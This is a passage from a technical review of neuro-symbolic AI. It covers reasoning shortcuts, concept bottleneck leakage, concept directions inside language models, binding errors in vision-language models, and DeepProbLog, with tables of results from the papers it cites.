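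The count depends on the knowledge in the rule, the concept combinations in the data, the loss that defines which maps are optimal, and the family of maps the network can learn. The 60 readings of the digit example show the effect of changing some of these.

| What training uses | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, with no two kinds of digit sharing a name | 36 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
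| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products and which digit is larger | 1 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| The two sums, with names for the images of 5 and 3 | 1 |

Sums and products together leave four possible readings. Both operations give the same result in either order, so the network can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3. The overview incorrectly states that only the intended reading remains.

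Counting deterministic maps is enough only under certain conditions. The identification result in the overview assumes that each picture determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the inference layer is less than fully certain about a mixture of two concept combinations with different answers. If these hold and the count is zero, every network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts. Probabilistic logic meets the last condition. The overview says that fuzzy logic built from t-norms does too, but the Łukasiewicz "or" is an exception. An even mixture of an empty road and a road with both hazards gives each concept 0.5, and the Łukasiewicz value of "stop" is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A network that gives 0.5 to both concepts in every "stop" picture would score perfectly.

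According to statistical learning theory, low error on answers usually places no limit on error on concepts when the network is unrestricted. The overview measures the knowledge in a rule by how many concept combinations a label rules out on average. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so with equal numbers of each label the average is 2. If the average is below its maximum, which is 3 here, some network has no error on answers but unlimited loss on concepts.

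The answer error puts a guaranteed limit on the concept error when one network reads k separate parts of the input and the rule gives different answers for different repeated values, as addition does for 3 + 3 and 7 + 7. If the network reads 3 as 7 with probability p, it reads a pair of 3s as two 7s with probability p² and gives 14 instead of 6. The concept error is limited to roughly the square root of the answer error, so an answer error of 1% allows a concept error on the order of 10%. For k parts, the limit is a kth root, and the number of examples needed to bring the concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k. The argument fails if the data contain no pairs of equal digits, as in the two-sum example.

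### Answer accuracy beside concept accuracy

A system can score high on answers while failing almost completely on concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained five kinds of system on three tasks. In the digit task, training covers only certain pairs of even digits and of odd digits. In the shapes task, the system decides whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. In the traffic task, it decides which actions are safe in computer-generated street scenes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

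| System | Digits: answers | Digits: concepts | Shapes: answers | Shapes: concepts | Traffic: answers | Traffic: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
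| CLIP with a classifier | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

DeepProbLog, which calculates the exact probability of each answer from the network's concept probabilities, got nearly every digit sum right while identifying almost no digits correctly. It used only about half of the available digits. The concept bottleneck model, the only one that received any concept labels, has the best concept scores in all three tasks. The concept scores in the last two rows are less reliable because those systems have no named concepts, so the researchers had to extract concepts after training.

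Bortolotti and colleagues chose these tasks because they provably allow shortcuts, so the scores don't show how common shortcuts are elsewhere. They also tested the traffic systems with the ambulance rule. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and the Logic Tensor Network's from 0.82 to 0.72. But the ordinary network's score fell furthest, from 0.93 to 0.47, and CLIP's fell least, to 0.81, even though CLIP had the lowest concept score. Wrong concepts therefore explain only part of these drops.

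A designer can look for shortcuts before training. The benchmark comes with a program, countrss, that writes the conditions on α as a logical formula and counts its solutions. For three bits that a network reads separately, the rule "all three are 1" has six solutions, one for each order of the bits. The rule "an odd number are 1" has 24, because the network can also flip the values of any two bits. With one training example instead of all eight, the count for the odd-number rule rises to 192.

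### SATNet and visual Sudoku

The problem remains when the reasoning happens inside the network's own vector space. SATNet, from 2019, is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. It represents true and false as vectors and searches for the arrangement that satisfies the most learned clauses, so training can pass error signals through it to an image network. Its developers reported that it solved 63.2% of Sudoku puzzles from pictures of the digits. Their image network reads single digits with 99.2% accuracy, which would limit the whole system to solving about 75% of puzzles.

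Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the training had leaked the digit labels. The loss compared all 81 cells with the solved puzzle, including the cells already filled in at the start. This makes no difference with symbolic input, because the layer leaves those cells unchanged, but with pictures it effectively provides a label for every digit image. When they left the given cells out of the loss, accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0%, even on the training puzzles, and the image network never read digits better than chance. Accuracy on symbolic Sudoku stayed at 97.6%.

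Even with the labels, eight of ten training runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the layer began to solve puzzles only after the image network had learned to read digits from the leaked labels. Chang and colleagues also designed a much easier test, where the system reads one digit and renames it using a fixed one-to-one mapping. Some versions of SATNet did no better than chance on it, though careful tuning brought accuracy to 99%.

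Unlike DeepProbLog, SATNet also got the answers wrong. Its task was harder because it had to learn the rules of Sudoku as well. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) grouped the digit images by appearance, then used a special loss to match each group to a symbol. With these additions, SATNet reached full performance on visual Sudoku without digit labels. The grouping supplied information about the digits that the logic layer could not provide.

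### Remedies and what they cost

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, and it works well on digits and simple shapes. But an unrestricted network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still misread others, so in the worst case someone has to label every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no concept.

Prototypes need far fewer labels. The network averages the vectors of a few labelled examples of each concept and classifies new inputs by their distance from those averages. With one labelled example per concept, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on the digit task and from 25% to 94% on the shapes task. The method depends on images of the same concept forming a cluster. Images of the same digit do, but images of WithinReach may not, because a knife within reach looks much like one that isn't.

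Training on several tasks adds rules that the same concepts have to satisfy, but it requires answers for every task. The choice of tasks also matters. In the digit table, comparing the digits leaves 15 readings, while multiplying them leaves four. Editing the rule has a similar effect and needs no new labels. A designer could add that a red and a green light never appear together, which stops the network from reading a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green. But adding a constraint to addition would turn it into a different operation. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) automates part of this work by having a solver search for every map that fits and then adding constraints until only the intended one remains. It also shows that checking swaps of two concepts is not enough, because a rotation of three or more may fit the rules even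 when no swap does.

Reconstruction requires the network to rebuild the image from its concepts, which it can't do if a 2 and a 5 share a name. The method needs no labels, but it only prevents concepts from merging. In the digit example it rules out 24 of the 60 readings, and the remaining wrong readings give each digit its own wrong name. It also requires an extra network and concepts that are easy to see. Rebuilding a whole street scene from "pedestrian, no red light" is unrealistic.

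Processing objects separately also needs no concept labels, and it reduced the driving count from 27 to one. Separating digit images is easy, but separating the objects in a street scene requires an object detector, which makes its own mistakes. In the kitchen, Hot and Sharp both depend on the object's appearance, so one network might predict both from a close-up while another predicts WithinReach from positions. This leaves four of the 84,375 maps. They differ only in the network's predictions of Sharp for hot objects, which the definition never uses.

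None of these remedies is known to be enough for realistic images. According to Marconato and colleagues, researchers have tried four of them on real dashcam images, and none prevented all shortcuts. The four were concept labels, prototypes, spreading predictions more evenly over the concepts, and training on concepts that logic infers from the answers.

### Showing where the meaning is uncertain

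When shortcuts remain, a system can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian and no red light, and nothing in training distinguishes the two concepts. A suitable prediction gives probability 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". Both lead to "stop", so the system remains certain of the answer.

Many concept extractors can't represent this because they predict each concept independently. If each concept has probability 0.5, "neither" has probability 0.25, and so does "go". Training penalises the probability given to "go" and pushes the network towards one confident reading, which may be wrong.

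A method called bears avoids the problem by training several concept extractors that all give correct answers but disagree about the concepts as much as possible. Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty for Pedestrian and RedLight, and low uncertainty for a green light, which the rule and data determine. Five to ten extractors are usually enough. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matches or improves on bears in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and how often it gets concepts right on unfamiliar data.

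These methods don't correct any meanings, but they show which concepts a person should distrust and where labels would help most. Asking people to label the concepts these methods rated most uncertain reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary system's confidence, which is often high even for concepts it has misread.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model ties its units to names through labels. A network first predicts a fixed list of concepts, and a simple layer, usually a weighted sum, then predicts the answer from them. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, give the usual training objective for k concepts, which adds

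−(1/k) Σⱼ log p(cⱼ | x)

to the loss on the answer. Here cⱼ is the label for concept j. The unit called Sharp gets its name because training rewards it for being high on pictures that people labelled sharp. The simple last layer lets a person see how much each concept contributed to an answer.

A unit can match its labels and still carry other information. Suppose the Sharp unit outputs 0.9 for sharp objects within reach and 0.8 for sharp objects out of reach. Both values count as "sharp", so its accuracy is perfect, but the last layer can use the difference to tell whether the object is within reach. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts, as in this example, from extra information about the answer itself. Some designs also let the last layer use features that bypass the concepts.

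To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues trained one classifier on people's labels for a set of concepts and another on the model's predictions of them. They started with the concepts least related to the answer and added more step by step. If the classifier trained on predictions gives better answers, the predictions must contain extra information. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained with expert labels scored 0.10 for leakage on bird photographs, 0.18 on computer-generated shapes and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities.

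Concept names become even less informative when a model uses many concepts. According to *Concept Flow Models* (2026), if a simple classifier can separate the classes using an image's vector, it can very probably also do so using random "concepts", once there are about as many of them as the vector has dimensions. A model can therefore answer well using many meaningless concepts.

One remedy is to round each prediction to yes or no before the last layer uses it. In the Sharp example, 0.9 and 0.8 would both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc way to restrict information. Designs that represent each concept by a whole vector let more information through and tend to leak more. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), such a design had about twice the leakage of a standard model on two measures. The design with almost no leakage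 predicted answers directly from the image, so its concepts had little to leak. These figures come from one training run, and the measures are still new. For example, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested theirs mainly on synthetic data in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

### What human correction achieves

If a bottleneck model misses a knife's sharpness, a person can set Sharp to 1, and the last layer recalculates the answer. Some versions learn to apply such corrections to similar pictures later. The correction works as intended only if the last layer uses the Sharp unit as a measure of sharpness alone. In the leaking example, replacing 0.8 with 1 would also change what the last layer infers about reach, and could make the model classify a knife on a high shelf as dangerous. However, Debole and colleagues note that leakage has made models more robust to corrections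 in some settings.

Human correction is less likely to reveal a reasoning shortcut, because the final answers are correct and people have no reason to check the concepts behind them. If a person changes "red light" to "pedestrian", the car still stops, so the correction is useful only as a new concept label for training.

Bottleneck models have an additional problem because they usually learn the last layer instead of being given a rule. Without concept labels, the network and the last layer can be wrong in ways that cancel out. For example, Pedestrian could come to mean "the road is clear", while the learned rule stops the car whenever Pedestrian is false. Renaming the concept would fix that case, but in other cases the network mixes concepts in ways that renaming can't undo. According to the overview, even accurate concepts don't guarantee that the model has learned the right rule.

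### Concept labels from pretrained models

Label-free bottleneck models replace human labels with the outputs of a pretrained model such as CLIP. Debole and colleagues tested several on the celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict a person's labelled gender from 39 other attributes. Concept quality in this table is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if every picture with a concept scores above every picture without it.

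| Source of concept labels | Answer F1 | Concept quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA, asked about each concept | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| CLIP similarities, used directly | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CLIP similarities, used for training | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The label-free models gave equally good or better answers from much worse concepts. Guessing would normally give a concept quality of about 0.5, and three of the models scored lower, which random labelling mistakes would not explain. "No beard" was among the concepts the CLIP-based models mixed up most with others, perhaps partly because CLIP has difficulty with "no".

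The results depend heavily on how well the pretrained model recognises the subject matter. On the bird photographs, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were correct (precision), and it found 90% of those that were there (recall). The model trained on its labels reached a concept quality of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for human labels. On the computer-generated shapes, CLIP's precision and recall were both only about 30%, although its training data certainly included colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the pictures were too unlike that data.

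The experiments did not include larger vision-language models, which would probably make fewer labelling mistakes. Better labels alone would not prevent leakage, since the models trained on expert labels also leaked.

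## Logical structure that networks learn without being given it

Designers supply rules, concept labels and fixed vector codes. Large networks train mostly on ordinary text and images, with little of this help, but some researchers argue that these networks form usable symbols anyway. If they do, a shared representation might not need a special design. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who look for concepts among the vectors inside trained language models, then change those vectors to see how the output changes.

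### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a high-level concept as a direction in its representation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes this as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) use a version based on how adding a vector changes the output.

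A language model turns the text so far into a vector t and compares it with a fixed vector g(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(t · g(y)). Adding a vector d to t therefore changes the log odds between two words by

d · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

whatever the text is. For d to represent "animal", adding it must make animal words more likely. It must not change the odds between "dog" and "eagle", which are both animals, or affect an independent concept such as the language of the text. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with d.

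Park and colleagues prove that a category's vector is then at right angles to the difference between its subcategories' vectors. Suppose animal is (2, 0), mammal is (2, 1) and bird is (2, −1). The difference between mammal and bird is (0, 2), which is at right angles to animal, so moving along the animal direction favours neither mammal nor bird. Mammal and bird still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because both include the animal vector.

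They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. They first rescaled the word vectors to vary equally in all directions. Then, for each of 593 noun categories, they took 70% of the words and searched for a vector that had a high and nearly equal inner product with all of them. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out 30% scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

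Next, they added the direction from plant to animal to the text vectors. This raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for an individual pair could easily change by a factor of three. The experiment also tests the word vectors more than the model's reasoning, because by the formula above, the change depends only on the direction and the two words, not on the layers that process the text.

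### Categories from word statistics

Right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because most pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. A forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, tested an early version of the paper and found the same pattern almost everywhere, even where it should not appear.

The published version controls for this by estimating each category's vector from a separately chosen 70% of its words, so a subcategory's words are not automatically among its parent's. With the real word vectors, the difference between the subcategory's vector and its parent's stays nearly at right angles to the parent's. With shuffled vectors, the cosine of that angle moves to about −0.2. The pattern therefore depends on what the words mean, or at least on how people use them.

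Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace this geometry to which words appear near each other in text. The closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they occur together. In one fitted example, the association shrinks by about 70% with each WordNet step between the words.

A simplified case with flower, tree, bird and fish shows why this matters. Let the association be a for a word with itself, b for two words in the same category and c for two words in different categories, with a > b > c. The older method word2vec in effect builds its word vectors from the main patterns, or eigenvectors, in the table of these values. One pattern is the same for all four words, and the others are:

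| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | What it separates | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Plants from animals | a + b − 2c |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Flower from tree | a − b |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Bird from fish | a − b |

The first pattern is stronger because b is larger than c, so the broad distinction comes before the narrow ones. All three are at right angles to each other, even though word2vec is given no information about categories.

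The vectors of word2vec and Gemma-2B both fit this prediction much better than shuffled vectors do. Vectors calculated from the co-occurrence formula alone also come close to the 90-degree angles that Park and colleagues found. So models do have this geometry, but they don't need a special mechanism for categories to produce it. The theory does not yet cover how transformers train.

Fixed word vectors can't cover a property such as WithinReach, which depends on the scene.

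### Readable directions and used directions

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) approximated a model's computation on texts such as "Tokyo is part of" with a linear map from the vector for "Tokyo" in one hidden layer to the vector for "Japan" in a later one. Running the map backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the earlier layer. They fitted the maps on some branches of a hierarchy, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

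Accuracy is the share of cases in which the direction with the largest inner product belongs to the right category. To measure causality, the researchers subtracted the right category's direction, added another category's, and checked whether the model now gave the other category a higher probability. Each cell shows accuracy, then causality.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
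|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

Random directions of the same size almost never worked, so the choice of direction matters. But a direction can be easy to read and still have little effect on the output, as with organisms in Qwen3 14B. The model may rely on another direction or not use this information at all. The causality score is also lenient, because the new category only has to rank above the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new category became the top choice among all candidate answers only 31% of the time.

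A stricter test is whether an edit has the right consequences. If an edit moves Paris from France to Japan, the model should also move Paris from Europe to Asia, but an edit that moves Paris to Germany should leave it in Europe. Editing only the direct category sometimes produced both kinds of effect, but success varied across models and subjects. The directions can also contradict one another. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but gave fish instead of mammals as the next category up.

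### Binding identifiers and abstract variables

To follow a text, a language model has to keep track of facts that hold only in that text. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described how models do this, using texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model adds matching marks, called binding identifiers, to the vectors for Alice and France, and a different pair of matching marks to the vectors for Bob and Thailand. When asked where Alice lives, the model looks for the country with the matching mark.

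Feng and Steinhardt tested this by editing the vectors. When they replaced a country's vectors with those of another country from a different text, the model answered with the new country but kept the pairing. When they swapped only the marks, the answers swapped too. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, Pythia and LLaMA. Because each word keeps its own vector, the model can record a pairing by adding a mark, without vector products. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) similarly finds that language models look up facts by the order in which they were mentioned.

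Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism in Llama 3 70B that also applies rules. They gave the model short sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and it had to complete a new one with the same pattern. After "la ti la" and "ga na ga", for instance, the correct continuation of "wo fe" is "wo".

Three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, do this in turn. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers turn tokens into variables, based on which tokens are the same. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern. Retrieval heads in later layers find the token that the predicted variable stands for. The researchers copied the heads' outputs between runs that differed in the rule or in which token had which role, and the model's predictions changed as they should if the heads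 work this way.

Nobody designed these mechanisms, and both work the same way regardless of the content they handle. That is close to Harnad's definition of a symbol system, but it doesn't solve the grounding problem.

### Binding errors in pictures

Vision-language models process a picture and a question together, but they still mix up objects in crowded pictures. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, attribute this to interference between objects that share some features. They first measured how similarly the model Qwen2.5-VL represents single letters of different colours. Its representation of a green T was moderately similar to those of a green L and a red T. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if letters share codes for colour and shape, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination of colour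 and shape has its own code.

The researchers then had the model look for a target, such as a green T, among 50 letters. Letters that shared the target's colour or shape drew more attention than letters that shared neither. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not change how the model represents the letters.

Their remedy has more direct support. The model lists the objects one at a time, giving each one's coordinates, then its shape and colour, before it answers. Haputhanthri and colleagues compared this pointing method with training the same model to answer immediately. Both versions learned to find a single target almost perfectly. With more targets in the picture, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version stayed accurate. After training on pictures with up to ten objects, the pointing version could also count 11 to 15 objects,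 while the other version's accuracy fell to 0%. Pointing also helped on real photographs, though both versions had trouble there even with numbers of objects they had trained on.

Pointing also changes what happens inside the model. Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point, attends to one object at a time while it writes the coordinates. To test whether this attention determines the coordinates, the researchers replaced the attention map for point A with the one for point B. They measured the effect with a score adapted from Yang and colleagues:

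s = (B′ − A′) + (A − B)

Here A and B are the model's scores for the two points before the replacement, and A′ and B′ are its scores afterwards. If nothing changes, s is 0, and it grows as the model shifts towards B. The effect was strongest in layer 19, in a few attention heads that the researchers call search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Blocking even a few of them from attending to the picture lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking random heads did not.

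This training relied on computer-generated lists of objects for specific tasks, and the researchers doubt that it would be practical for a much wider range of tasks. The remedy also makes the model behave more like a modular system. The model's list of positions, shapes and colours resembles the statements that a modular system passes to its logical part, except that the same network writes and reads the list.

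### Do vision and language converge?

A shared representation space would need little design if image models and text models learned the same one on their own. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that sufficiently well-trained models converge on equivalent representations even when they learn from different kinds of data. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues dispute a strong version of this hypothesis.

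They ask when a linear map could take every concept's picture vector to its text vector. If the map preserves distances, any two concepts must be as similar in pictures as in text. Even if it doesn't, linear relations must carry over, so if zebra = horse + stripes holds for the picture vectors, it must also hold for the text vectors.

The similarity between two photographs often differs from the similarity between their captions. Two city photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44. Two pictures of birds had a similarity of −0.06, but their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Across a large set of captioned photographs, the typical difference in similarity between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models. For CLIP's own image and text encoders, it was 2.9 times.

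Vision models also do worse than text models on analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". On 15,455 analogies, every text model placed the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. The choice of concepts probably explains part of this gap, since some concepts, such as countries, are hard to photograph.

These results do not strictly rule out a linear map, because the condition concerns exact relations, and real vectors satisfy hardly any. When there are fewer concepts than dimensions, a map that matches every pair usually exists, but it may only memorise those pairs. A better test is whether the map works for concepts not used to fit it.

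Gideoni and colleagues ran such a test by connecting trained vision networks to trained language models. They left a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, out of the paired pictures and captions, although each network had already learned them separately. The table shows how often the combined system recognised those concepts, in percent.

| System | Concepts left out | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
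| Matching pictures to text, 210 million parameters | 3.8 | 81.0 |
| Captioning, 210 million parameters | 1.2 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5 | 87.3 |

LLaVA described a pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust", so some visual information reached the language model, but the name did not. The vision network could classify the object and the language model had learned the word, but the link between the visual category and the word was missing.

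Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist at any scale because pictures and text contain different information. The caption "green" doesn't specify the shade, for instance. This is a good reason to expect imperfect alignment, but they did not measure alignment on the largest current models, and the vision models' analogy scores rose slightly with size. They accept that partial convergence is likely.

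They also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision networks. Versions whose vision network was better aligned with the language model did better on four benchmarks of common failures. This is a correlation, and they have not yet shown that improving the alignment reduces the failures.

### What new combinations require

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a network's vectors must look like for it to recognise new combinations of familiar properties. They require that a linear classifier trained on some combinations classify all of them correctly, and that it give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. For yes-or-no properties and standard training, they prove that under these requirements every vector must be a sum with one part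 for each property, and that changing different properties must move the vector in directions at right angles to each other.

Suppose a cold, blunt object is at (0, 0), heating an object adds (2, 0), and sharpening it adds (0, 2). Standard training tends towards the boundary between cold and hot that is as far as possible from both classes. Here that boundary lies where the first entry is 1, and it classifies all four combinations of temperature and sharpness correctly.

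Suppose sharpening adds (1, 2) instead, which is not at right angles to (2, 0). A classifier trained on the two cold objects, at (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the hot, sharp object at (3, 2) puts the boundary where the first entry is 2. The hot, blunt object, at (2, 0), is on that boundary, so the classifier can't classify it as hot or cold.

In the vision models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, sums of property vectors explain part of the relevant variation. The models score between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means that these sums explain all of it, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The vectors for changes in different properties have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with higher scores on the first measure also recognise unseen combinations of properties more accurately.

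The theorem applies to linear classifiers under a strict requirement, and it covers which properties a picture contains but not which object has them. If a picture contains several objects, a plain sum of their properties would not show which property belongs to which object. Haputhanthri and colleagues attribute binding errors, in which a network assigns a property to the wrong object, to this kind of shared code. The structure that helps a network recognise its first hot, blunt object may also make it more likely to mix up the properties of two objects in the same picture.

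### From a direction to a definition

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds logical concepts out of directions. An object has an attribute if its inner product with the attribute's direction is above a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. A bird, for example, might be anything that can fly, has feathers and lays eggs. "And" combines the attribute lists of two concepts. "Or" gives the smallest concept that covers both of them, which can be too large, as it can with boxes. For the stove and the knife at the table's edge, "or" gives everything within reach, including the toy.

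Xiong proves that these concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a largest common part and a smallest common cover. This is true for any set of directions and thresholds, even random ones, so the proof doesn't show that the lattice matches meaningful categories. Xiong also reports evidence, based on attribute labels from GPT-4o, that it does match them for parts of WordNet.

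A single direction can represent the kitchen definition exactly. If Hot, Sharp and WithinReach are each 1 or 0, then

2 × Hot + Sharp + WithinReach

is at least 2 for every dangerous object and at most 1 for every safe one. A classifier trained on photographs labelled "dangerous" could find this direction. It could also find Hot + Sharp, which is wrong only about cold, sharp objects out of reach. If few of the photographs show a knife on a high shelf, the two directions will have nearly the same accuracy.

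An intervention may not distinguish them either. If adding a direction makes a robot avoid an object, the robot's behaviour depends on that direction, but that could be true of both. A researcher would have to change one property at a time. For example, moving the knife out of reach should make it safe, but moving the hot stove out of reach should change nothing. A direction that gives the right answer for all eight combinations of properties, on new photographs, follows the definition at least in those cases. The test of higher categories by Sakata and colleagues comes closest to this, with mixed results.

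## Keeping perception and logic separate: gains and costs

In a modular system, a network estimates Hot, Sharp and WithinReach from the photograph, and a separate program applies the definition of Dangerous to those estimates. The system therefore doesn't need a direction for Dangerous. The program can use only what the network passes to it, so the result depends heavily on what that includes.

### DeepProbLog: probabilities for a logic program

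DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities, by letting neural networks supply those probabilities. In the standard example, it learns to add two handwritten digits. The programmer writes one rule: two images add up to Z if the first shows a digit X, the second shows a digit Y, and X + Y = Z. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system finds the probability that two images add up to 1.

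1. It lists the ways to get 1, which are 0 + 1 and 1 + 0.
2. A network gives each image a probability for every digit. Suppose the first image gets 0.8 for 0 and 0.1 for 1, and the second gets 0.2 for 0 and 0.6 for 1.
3. The system turns the list into a logical formula, and the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.
4. The circuit calculates 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

If the correct sum is 1, training raises this result. Its derivative is 0.6 with respect to the first image's probability for 0, and 0.2 with respect to its probability for 1. Training therefore adjusts the network's weights to push its prediction for the first image mainly towards 0. The network learns to read digits this way without digit labels.

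Manhaeve and colleagues compared the system with an ordinary image network that takes both pictures and chooses one of the 19 possible sums. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |

With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs. The comparison also measures the value of giving DeepProbLog the addition rule, which the ordinary network has to learn from examples.

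In the program listings of *DeepProbLog* (2018), moving from one-digit to two-digit addition takes little new code, mainly a rule that builds a number from a list of digits. The network from the one-digit task then added two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy and no further training. Training on 15,000 two-digit sums gave 95.2%, compared with 60.9% for an ordinary network trained on the same data. The small drop from 97.2% on one-digit sums is about what one would expect from errors passing into the logic. If two digits are both right 97.2% of the time, four are all right about 94.5% of the time.

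The network passes the program only ten probabilities per image, so all other information is lost, including any connection between the images. Suppose the same person wrote both digits and writes 1s and 7s that look alike. The sum is then probably 2 or 14. But if the network gives each image a 0.5 probability of being 1 and 0.5 of being 7, the program treats the two digits as independent and gives the most probability to 8. A programmer can add rules that make the digits depend on each other, but has to anticipate the need.

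The perception network can pass wrong meanings to the logic as easily as right ones. In a simplified poker game, four of ten training runs failed because the network swapped or merged card ranks, for instance by reading queens as aces.

### The neuro-symbolic concept learner: programs that call vectors

The neuro-symbolic concept learner keeps concepts as vectors and uses a program only for the reasoning. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, trained it on questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. A typical question is whether the red object left of the green cube has the same shape as the purple matte object.

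An object detector first finds the objects, and a second network turns each one into a vector. For every attribute, such as shape, a further small network maps the object's vector into a space for that attribute alone. Each concept is a learned vector in one of these spaces. The probability that object o is a cube is

σ((cos(shape(o), cube) − γ)/τ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ and τ are constants.

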